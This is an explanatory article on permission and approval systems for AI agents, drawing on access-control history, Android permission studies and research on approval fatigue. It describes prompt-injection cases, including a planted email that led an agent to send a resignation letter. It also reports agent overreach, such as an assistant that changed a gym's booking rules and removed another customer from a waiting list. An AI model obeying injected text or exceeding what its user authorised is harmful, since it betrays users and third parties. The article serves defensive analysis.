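# Permission systems that let users govern what AI features and agents may touch

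## What does a permission control when an AI acts for a user?

A permission lets software use a resource, such as a mailbox or a camera, or take a kind of action, such as sending a message. Operating systems have handled permissions since the 1960s, when people began sharing computers and needed to be kept out of one another's files. They now also have to handle permissions for a new kind of program, built on large language models, that reads people's mail, opens their files and spends their money for them. The text such a program reads can change what it does next.

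An AI feature is a function built into an app, browser or operating system that uses a language model on the user's data, like the summary at the top of an inbox. A person reads the result and decides what to do. In an agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from four other countries, makes the same distinction. Generative AI makes content for people to use, while agentic AI connects to other software and acts without waiting for them. A summary feature becomes an agent if it gains a tool for sending mail, even if the underlying model stays the same.

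Agents have no standard design, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists four core parts: a language model, a system prompt (the developer's standing description of the agent's purpose), a memory of past interactions and user data, and a set of tools. To book a flight, an agent picks a travel reservation tool, collects the traveller's name and date of birth, forms a plan, and calls the tool with the details filled in.

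Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the week's email and add a flight to the calendar. The software around the model passes it the request and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to a piece of software with named arguments. In this case, it asks to search the mailbox from Monday to today. Ordinary code runs the search and appends the messages to the text the model is working from. The messages include the airline's confirmation, and the model's second tool call creates a calendar entry with a title, a date and a time. The loop continues until the model produces a closing reply instead of another call. The model never accesses the mailbox directly. It produces text and other code acts on that text, so developers can put a check between the two.

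The same assistant can also send mail and open files, which this errand doesn't require but the user may want tomorrow. Developers tend to connect everything at once because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an agent can use only the tools and data it has information about. Now suppose one of the week's messages comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statement to an outside address.

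### Why the stranger's message can work

The message is a prompt injection, which is text written into material the model reads to make it follow someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes almost the same scenario as a hypothetical, with tax documents in place of the bank statement. It also describes an attack that worked in the company's own tests of the agent in its Atlas browser. A language model trained to attack the agent planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across that email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant model.

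The weakness comes from how these applications combine text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treating the response as if there were a firm boundary between the two. Database programmers once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. They fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that no input can run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It takes one sequence of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers do label each passage by its source, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models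 identify who is speaking by how a passage sounds rather than by its label.

*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this to the American telephone network of the 1960s, where playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone gave the caller free calls because control signals travelled on the same line as voices. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, but the problem was fixed only in the 1980s, when a new standard gave the signals their own channel. Schneier doubts that anyone can yet do the same for language models, because their usefulness depends on the text they read changing what they do. In the errand, the flight details arrive in an email from outside, and the user wants that email to determine what goes into the calendar. The assistant has to let one outsider's text shape its actions while preventing the other outsider's text from doing so.

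None of this proves that separation is impossible, and Schneier expects that some researcher will eventually manage it. But David C thinks full mitigation may never come, and OpenAI, which sells the agent in question, calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The attacks are also getting harder to spot by their wording. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones in real use increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives with a plausible story, more than a direct command to ignore earlier instructions.

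Planted instructions already exist on the web, but they are rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions, on 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Site operators had added about four-fifths of them, and many of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content or expose AI bots rather than to rob anyone. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed instructions written as plausible stories. An inbox is also more exposed than a random web page, because anyone with the address can put text into it and choose whose assistant will read it.

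The effect of a prompt injection depends on what the software can do. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported on real phishing emails, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant as well as the usual lure for the recipient. The hidden text could make a summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction to add a false priority item about changing a supplier's payment details. In both cases the attacker still needs a person to open the attachment or wire the money, but may not need one if the software is an agent that can send mail or make payments.

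### Lists, tickets and the confused deputy

Most of the vocabulary for limiting what a program can do was in place by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. An access control list is attached to an object, such as a file, and names everyone who may use it. The system checks the list when someone asks for access. A capability is an unforgeable ticket for a particular object, and whoever holds the ticket can use the object by presenting it. Either method can express the paper's airline example, in which a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but only the boarding staff may print the full passenger list for a flight.

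They also wrote the standard statement of the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For the errand, that means permission to read one week of mail and write one calendar entry. Permissions are looser in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate lists, as typical mistakes, a calendar bot with access to everybody's meetings and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

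A system that fails closed refuses whatever no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder call this fail-safe defaults and credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that people soon notice a rule that wrongly refuses access, but a rule that wrongly allows it can go unnoticed for years because normal use never exercises it. They add that the system should check every access and be cautious about reusing the results of earlier checks. This advice still applies to agents, since the Directorate warns that if the system evaluates an agent's access rights only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is out of date.

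Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but it does not determine whose purposes that authority serves. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

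The user had no right to touch the billing file. The compiler did, but it couldn't specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's for a given job. Tymshare first patched the system so that a program could declare which of the two it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name, and the compiler holds a separate ticket for the statistics file. A user who has no ticket for the billing file therefore can't give the compiler one.

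The stranger's email works the same way, with the stranger supplying the instruction and the address, and the assistant supplying the authority to read the statement and send it. Hardy's remedy only partly works here. Once the compiler had a ticket for each job, fixed code would use the right one every time, but a model chooses its ticket based on text that the stranger partly wrote. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

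On that assumption, a permission limits damage. If the assistant can't send mail, the stranger's message can still spoil a summary or plant a false appointment, but the bank statement probably won't leak. It could still leak through a calendar tool that can invite guests, because invitations can carry text to outsiders, whatever the tool's permission is called.

David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's mail could not either. But applied strictly, the rule would also stop the errand, because the airline has no right to write in the user's calendar. Somebody therefore has to decide which uses of an outsider's text are acceptable, and when.

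### When the user grants access, and who writes the rules

Users see installation-time permissions before an app first runs, usually as a list to accept or decline. Runtime permissions appear at the moment of use, such as when a map app requests the phone's location. To connect an AI assistant to email through OAuth, a standard for connecting online services, the user signs in to the mail provider and approves a list of scopes, which limit what the assistant's service may do. The provider then issues a token, which the service presents with each request until the token expires or the user revokes it. The service never has the user's password. The token is in effect a ticket in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, and it often grants access to the whole mailbox.

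Wu and colleagues argue that both older arrangements work poorly for agents. Approval at installation requires knowing in advance what the program will need, but an agent's needs depend on the task and on what it finds along the way. Approval at the moment of use suits a phone app that uses only a few resources, but an agent may need several pieces of personal data for a single request, and approving each one could take the user as much effort as doing the task by hand. They still see a use for installation-time permissions in managing OAuth connections. But the user in the example may have connected the mailbox weeks ago, before there was a flight to add or a stranger's message to worry about, and the token that lets the agent find a booking also lets it forward a statement.

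*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) separates policies that a vendor sets for everyone who uses a product from policies that each user sets. Its example is a vendor's rule that passport details may go only to recognised airlines. This rule blocks a customer's agent from sending the details to a small specialist travel agency, and permits sending them to airlines even when a user never wants them shared. A vendor can write its rule once, with expert help, and protect people who never open a settings page, but only the user knows about the specialist agency. However, users who set their own rules will make errors when they must translate what they want protected into a very different specification language, as Saltzer and Schroeder had already pointed out.

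### What the assistant can do, may do and was asked to do

The stranger's email raises three separate questions, about what the assistant can do, what it may do and what the user asked it to do. What it can do depends on its tools and tokens, which let it forward a bank statement. What it may do depends on rules set by the vendor, the user or a third party such as an employer. Here the user has allowed it to send mail, and perhaps no rule mentions bank statements. The user asked it to read the week's email and make a calendar entry. Only that request clearly excludes forwarding the statement, and a conventional permission doesn't reflect it, because such a permission grants access to a resource without tying the access to a task.

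An agent may also be able to carry out a request from someone who has no authority to make it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent can delete the logs, but nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to order the deletion.

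Overreach, an action outside what the user's task authorised, can also happen without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted the result but had not explicitly approved the means, and the assistant could not put the other customer back on the list. Even a perfect filter for planted instructions would not have prevented this, because there were none.

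## What happened when phones asked users for permission?

Most of the evidence on how people respond to permission requests comes from Android phones. Before version 6.0, released in 2015, Android used installation-time permissions, and users had to accept everything on an app's list or do without the app. Google did not screen apps before release, so it relied on users to read the list and notice, say, a wallpaper app that wanted to send text messages.

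Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether users noticed, understood and acted on permission warnings. They used a model from research on warnings, in which a person must notice a warning, understand it, believe it, care about the danger and then act. If any step fails, the later ones are irrelevant. The researchers left out belief and motivation because most participants did not get past the understanding step.

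In September 2011, researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through ads inside apps. The next month they interviewed 25 more in a coffee shop, without revealing that they studied security. Each interviewee installed a coupon app on their own phone while thinking aloud. After they had passed the permissions page, the interviewer asked what had been on it.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory study, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked, not counting one who had never installed an app without help. Another ten knew that the page listed permissions but ignored them, and three of those ten said, unprompted, that they used to look. The remaining ten (42%) did not know the list existed, and two of them thought the page contained legal terms. The two studies match so closely partly by luck, since 4 out of 24 is compatible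 with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 37%.

Understanding was worse, with only 8 of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answering all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though about half of all answers included at least one correct option. In the laboratory, people explained the permissions of an app they already used and scored 39% on average.

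Many of the mistakes came from the large category headings. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it allowed credit card charges as thought it allowed calls. People also struggled to tell what an app couldn't do, since they had to know which other permissions existed, and Android then had 134. Of the 21 interviewees whose app could not send text messages, 11 thought it could, some because they assumed that internet access covered it.

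Still, five of the 25 interviewees were aware of permissions and described at least 70% of them correctly, and two of those five had cancelled an installation because of them. Felt and colleagues suggested that such a minority might protect everyone else by complaining in reviews, which nearly all the interviewees read. Five people in all could give details of an app they had rejected over its permissions, but two of them scored very poorly on comprehension. So the chain is not quite as strict as in the model, because people sometimes act on a warning they have misunderstood.

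Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012), in *A Conundrum of Permissions*, asked 20 people in Pittsburgh and Seattle to explain ten permissions as if to a less technical friend. Nobody understood all ten, and most people repeated the words on the screen. One guessed that "coarse (network-based) location" referred to a satellite, and another wondered if it had to do with roaming. Some thought that "read contact data" covered only their own name and number, because it came under the heading "your personal information". Many said that they read or at least skimmed the permissions screen. Felt and colleagues observed less attention than that, but people tend to overstate how much they read. All 20 believed or hoped that someone was vetting apps before release, and those who believed it had little reason to study the permissions.

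### Asking at the moment of use

Android's designers had put the request at installation because they thought people who see too many prompts start saying OK to all of them. But users dismissed the installation list just as readily, and it didn't show which feature needed which permission. When a location request appears after the user taps "find my nearest shop", the reason for it is mostly clear. According to *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026), findings like those of Felt and Kelley motivated the switch to runtime permissions in Android 6.0. The iPhone already worked this way for a few kinds of data. Felt and colleagues, however, had advised against letting users grant permissions one at a time until users understood them better.

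A year before the switch, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how often apps used the access they had. They gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that logged every request for a protected resource. The participants used these as their main phones for a week, and apps made 27 million requests. Three-quarters came from apps running without any sign to the user, mostly while the screen was off.

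The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had accessed and said whether they would have prevented it. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. They would have blocked 29% of requests when the app was visible and 43% when it was in the background. The most common reason was that the request seemed irrelevant to the app's function, such as an alarm clock requesting location. Participants were answering a survey, so blocking a request had no consequences for them, and some may have been wrong about what the app needed.

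Asking every time would be unworkable. The logs recorded about 5,100 requests per person per day, or one every 17 seconds, even counting only those that actually exposed sensitive data or sent a text. Asking only at first use, as the iPhone did and Android soon would, lets an app get approval when a request makes sense and then keep using the permission when it doesn't. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* later supported this concern in a study with a mock app, where seeing the app use a resource after a tap did not lead participants to expect it to use the same resource in the background.

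Wijesekera and colleagues drew on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is violated when information flows in a way that goes against the expectations of its setting. On this view, the system should ask again when the setting changes. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed software that would infer when the setting had changed and ask the user only then.

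### What people did under the new system

In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded real decisions after Android had made the change. Volunteers in ten countries and regions installed an app that logged their permission decisions for 30 days and asked them short questions right after some of those decisions. The study had 1,719 participants according to the published paper, and 1,780 according to an earlier account, Cao's 2020 thesis, *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors*.

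The participants denied 16.7% of roughly 36,000 requests, including 12.2% of those they had expected and 26.9% of those they had not. Their reasons were mostly sensible, concerning whether the app needed the access or whether they wanted the feature, and relatively few said they had just wanted to dismiss the screen. These results are more encouraging than those from 2012, but people still granted nearly three-quarters of the unexpected requests. The participants may also have been more relaxed about privacy than most people, since they had all agreed to let researchers monitor their phones for ten dollars.

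Cao and colleagues also report that people denied 7.1% of requests that the app explained, compared with 15.4% of those it didn't. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of explanations. Some apps explain a request on their own screen, with a "Not now" button. If the user taps it, the app never makes the official request, so the refusal isn't counted. The researchers found 540 such refusals in English alone. Adding them to the 1,804 explained requests that users decided on would raise the denial rate for explained requests to about 28%, though this figure is rough because one person may have tapped "Not now" many times. The researchers left these refusals out because only 15% of apps gave explanations, but the explained requests in the comparison all came from those apps.

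Better timing did not end users' misunderstandings either. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better* found several common misunderstandings under the runtime system, based on the settings of 4,636 Android users, 20 interviews, and surveys of 1,559 people.

### Habituation

Three of the people Felt and colleagues interviewed had stopped reading permissions, possibly because of habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured habituation in people who knew exactly what to look for. The researchers built an app store, pretended it belonged to someone else, and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. A permission warning appeared before each download.

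The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on this list before starting, and the researchers warned them that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. Rejecting an app was easy because each day's category offered ten to choose from.

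The 102 students who stayed in the study saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell only to 76%. In a closing survey, students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7, compared with about 2 for the safe ones.

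The students may instead have learned from experience that the store was harmless, since none of the risky apps ever did any damage. The field experiment can't exclude this. But in a second experiment in the same paper, which used brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings declined over five days even though there was nothing to install. Attention recovered only partly overnight. In an earlier online experiment that the paper reviews, people saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed.

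### Grants that expire and grants that grow

Later versions of Android let users limit how long a grant lasts. Android 10 added the option to share location only while the app is in use, and Android 11 added one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera. Some users wanted such limits. In Cao and colleagues' study, people who had just granted a permission said 24% of the time that they would rather have granted it temporarily, and they were more likely to say so when they felt uneasy about granting it. Among participants with Android 10, two-thirds of location grants were for foreground use only.

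Android also withdraws permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for months. This is on by default, according to Android Authority's *How to Manage App Permissions on Android (And Which Ones to Revoke)*, so it protects people who never visit the settings page. Many people probably need that protection, because users had low awareness of which permissions their apps currently held in a field study of 132 Android users (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024, *I do (not) need that Feature!*), as summarised in *PermWatch* by Winterhalter, Moreno and colleagues.

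An app's access can also expand after the user has granted a permission. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one permission in a group, an app update can add another from that group without a prompt. For example, an app allowed to read text messages to pick up login codes can gain the ability to send them. Akanji and colleagues confirmed on phones running Android 16 that this still works in all nine groups they tested. One-time grants and automatic expiry do not change this.

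They also compared successive versions of 2.2 million apps and found that 17% had at some point added a permission in a group they already used. That figure overstates the current problem because it covers apps going back to 2013 and is based on what apps declared, not what users had granted. The number of apps doing this also fell, from about 22,000 in 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. But on one test phone with 214 apps, the researchers still counted 23 silent additions in 96 days. Announcing each one would have meant a notification about every four days, which seems a small burden.

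### Which of these findings apply to agents?

Habituation is the finding most likely to apply to agents, because it comes from how people respond to repetition and has little to do with phones. The students' performance fell sharply even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. An agent that asked for approval before every tool call could exceed that number in a single task.

The problem with asking only once should also apply to agents, and may well be worse. A phone app runs code that its developer wrote, so its tenth use of the address book will probably resemble its first, but what an agent does with a mailbox depends on what it has just read there. Agents also have an equivalent of permission groups, as when a user approves a connection for reading email and it later covers sending email too.

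The findings on comprehension are harder to apply to AI agents. Much of the confusion in 2012 was about vocabulary, and a platform with a fixed list of resources can reword and merge the entries, test them on users and give people years to learn them. By the time of Cao's study, Android had reduced the choices to 11 groups. Tool calls can't be reduced to a list like that because the danger is often in the arguments. The same call can send dinner plans to a friend or a bank statement to a stranger. But a request that names a file and a recipient is more concrete than "read phone state and identity", so people who read it may understand it better.

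Two of the safeguards that partly made up for users' inattention on phones look weaker for agents. Thousands of people install the same app, so a few careful readers can warn the rest, but when an agent proposes a tool call during a user's task, only that user sees it. Surprise at a request may also be a less reliable sign that something is wrong. Most people can tell that an alarm clock app doesn't need their location, but someone who delegates a task often doesn't know what steps it involves.

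Expiring permissions help against an app that keeps listening long after the user has forgotten about it. They help less against an injected instruction, because an agent can forward a bank statement during a one-time grant, and withdrawing the permission afterwards does not undo that.

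## Do people judge an agent's requests any better?

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many of them pause before an action and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny that one action. These users can usually read a command, which gives them an advantage over most phone users, but they also answer far more requests. A developer using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, may face dozens or hundreds a day, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

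Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. That makes the approval rate much weaker evidence of inattention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who judges every one correctly will approve 97%, but an inattentive user who occasionally presses the wrong button could have the same rate. Distinguishing between them requires knowing how often people refuse requests that they should refuse, and ordinary usage records don't show which requests those were. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't approve everything, but people can reject a plan they dislike even if it isn't dangerous.

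The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To get the missing number, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

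Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a second AI model that approves or blocks proposed actions in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had blocked. Subtraction gives the other figures in the table.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
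| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the person and the reviewer had both checked every command and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943. That is 6 more than the reviewer alone, and it raises the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' lapses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it let through. They caught about 5% of those, compared with 15% of the ones that it blocked. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, which makes the second check less useful.

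Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention from answering many approval prompts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Vance and colleagues followed the same people over time in their app-store experiment and saw the same kind of decline, so fatigue is still the more likely explanation for most of the drop.

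The testers had nothing to lose, and people may take more care on a project that matters to them. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. It's hard to know which effect was larger. All the planted commands were dangerous, so the experiment measures only misses, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default. Still, the measured rate was 14%, and the bias would have to be enormous for the true rate to be high enough to depend on.

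Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone checking one important change is likely to pay closer attention than someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon, so the recommendation is less inconsistent than it sounds.

### What programmers can see, and why they say yes

The experiment measured how often people missed the command but not what they were thinking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agent behaved, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none.

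They understood the agent mostly through what it left in view, such as changed files, logs and the reasoning it displayed. They knew less about how it chose its actions or when it would request permission. One found it impossible to follow the work of sub-agents, helpers that the main agent starts in parallel. Another had approved an action, then watched the agent do something different from what they expected. In the survey, 63% said they had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

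With this partial view, people rely on sensible rules of thumb. Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to let an agent read than do other things. Large majorities were also more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or when the request had clear bounds, and two-thirds were less willing when the request didn't fit the task. 56% would never grant full administrative control of the machine, and 59% would never grant access to email or other personal information. An assistant that sorts the inbox can't work without email access, so the programmers' limits would rule out a good part of what other people now use agents for.

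People find it harder to keep applying the rules after many requests. Of the respondents, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because the figure is self-reported. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Others blamed deadlines, and one complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

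For this reason, Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline and shouldn't count as a preference. A user may click "allow" because they read the command and wanted it, or only because they wanted the agent to get on with the job. Software that treats a long run of such clicks as a wish to stop being asked could make a permission permanent when the user was only tired.

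A refusal can be ambiguous as well. While debugging with OpenAI's Codex, one interviewee turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach still respected the refusals. Agents are designed to look for another way when blocked, and often that is what the user wants. But users press the same button whether they mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this by any means."

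Developers who carefully review their agents' code seem about as likely as others to approve actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. About 64% often approved at least one kind without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, too small a difference to mean much. Code review doesn't show everything an agent does, because an agent can read a password file and send it somewhere without changing the code the developer later inspects.

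Developers who knew of the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The more likely explanation is that developers who give their agents more freedom also run into more trouble and hear more about it, not that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Consistent with this, the survey found that people who granted more autonomy tended to read fewer requests. These habits are again self-reported.

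Developers who inspected diffs, which compare a file line by line before and after a change, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Many approval prompts don't help people judge an agent's requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which even a careful reader can't tell from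 the prompt.

The testers in Anthropic's 13.6% result had the easy version of the problem, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An attacker who controls part of what the agent reads has every reason to aim for a command that looks like setup.py.

### People outside software

Fewer experiments have involved people who don't program, and the largest didn't use approval prompts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online, about 39% in technical jobs and the rest students or workers in fields such as business, education and health care. Each completed three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, similar to the example of the stranger's message in the inbox, participants had an agent help them review and answer their email, and a malicious message led it to leak personal information in an automatic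 reply and then delete the evidence.

After the tasks, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes. Of the people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every response. For a third group, a dialog interrupted the work whenever the agent produced something suspicious, and people had to acknowledge it before continuing. In that group 25% noticed something, and the other three-quarters reported nothing unusual even though an alert had stopped their work. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, and the gap between 20% and 25% deserves little weight.

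With the general warning, technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else, at 6.8% against 9.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that expertise can make people more susceptible, because experts check the quality of the agent's work but trust its conduct. The difference is too small to establish that, but expertise didn't offer much protection. A sense of the stakes didn't either, since participants rated the medical task the most serious of the nine and noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

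These numbers measure whether people noticed an attack, not whether they would have approved it. A prompt that named the outside address might have alerted some of the email users. But in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the overreach when it came up. Asking people ahead of time doesn't guarantee good answers either. Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what an imagined assistant should be allowed to share, and granting too much and granting too little were both common.

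### Paying attention while doing something else

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user has to get the work done while also supervising the agent doing it. They connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 about automation in general. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is going on, so people are least ready to step in just when they have to. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, but newer experiments with agents fit the pattern.

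In one of these, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers found more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

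An obvious failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and all of them were judging finished work rather than requests for permission. If something similar holds for approval prompts, users may seldom be alert to a bad request, because things rarely go wrong after they answer a prompt. A better display may not fix this by itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's activity helped people find the agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly more accurate.

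How people divide the work with an agent seems to matter more than how hard they try to supervise it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised an agent on live websites in four ways. The method affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they managed to correct one they could see. Methods built around a plan led to fewer problematic actions.

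Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on manipulative web interfaces, which steer visitors into choices they didn't intend. Having a person watch made the manipulation less likely to succeed in 14 of 16 tasks. People often prevented it by stopping the task, though some missed actions that went by too fast. They had the advantage of seeing the manipulative page while the agent worked. The user of a mail assistant may never see an instruction hidden in an email, and the request to approve an action may be their only sign of it.

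## What has a user agreed to when they give an agent a task?

Approval prompts cover only some of what an agent does. For the rest, the agent relies on the original request and on permissions the user granted earlier, perhaps for another purpose. In the flight example, the user asks the agent to read the week's email and add a flight to the calendar. That request clearly covers searching the mailbox and creating the entry, but clearly not forwarding a bank statement. It is harder to explain why, or to say which of the less obvious actions it covers.

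Agreement usually counts only if it is specific, informed, freely given and revocable. The person must agree to a particular action and purpose, know what will follow, be able to refuse without unreasonable consequences, and be able to change their mind later. Someone who clicks "allow" without reading the prompt has not given informed agreement, and many of the approvals in the studies of phones and coding agents were probably given this way.

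### Consent, authority and context

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation turns these conditions into law. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

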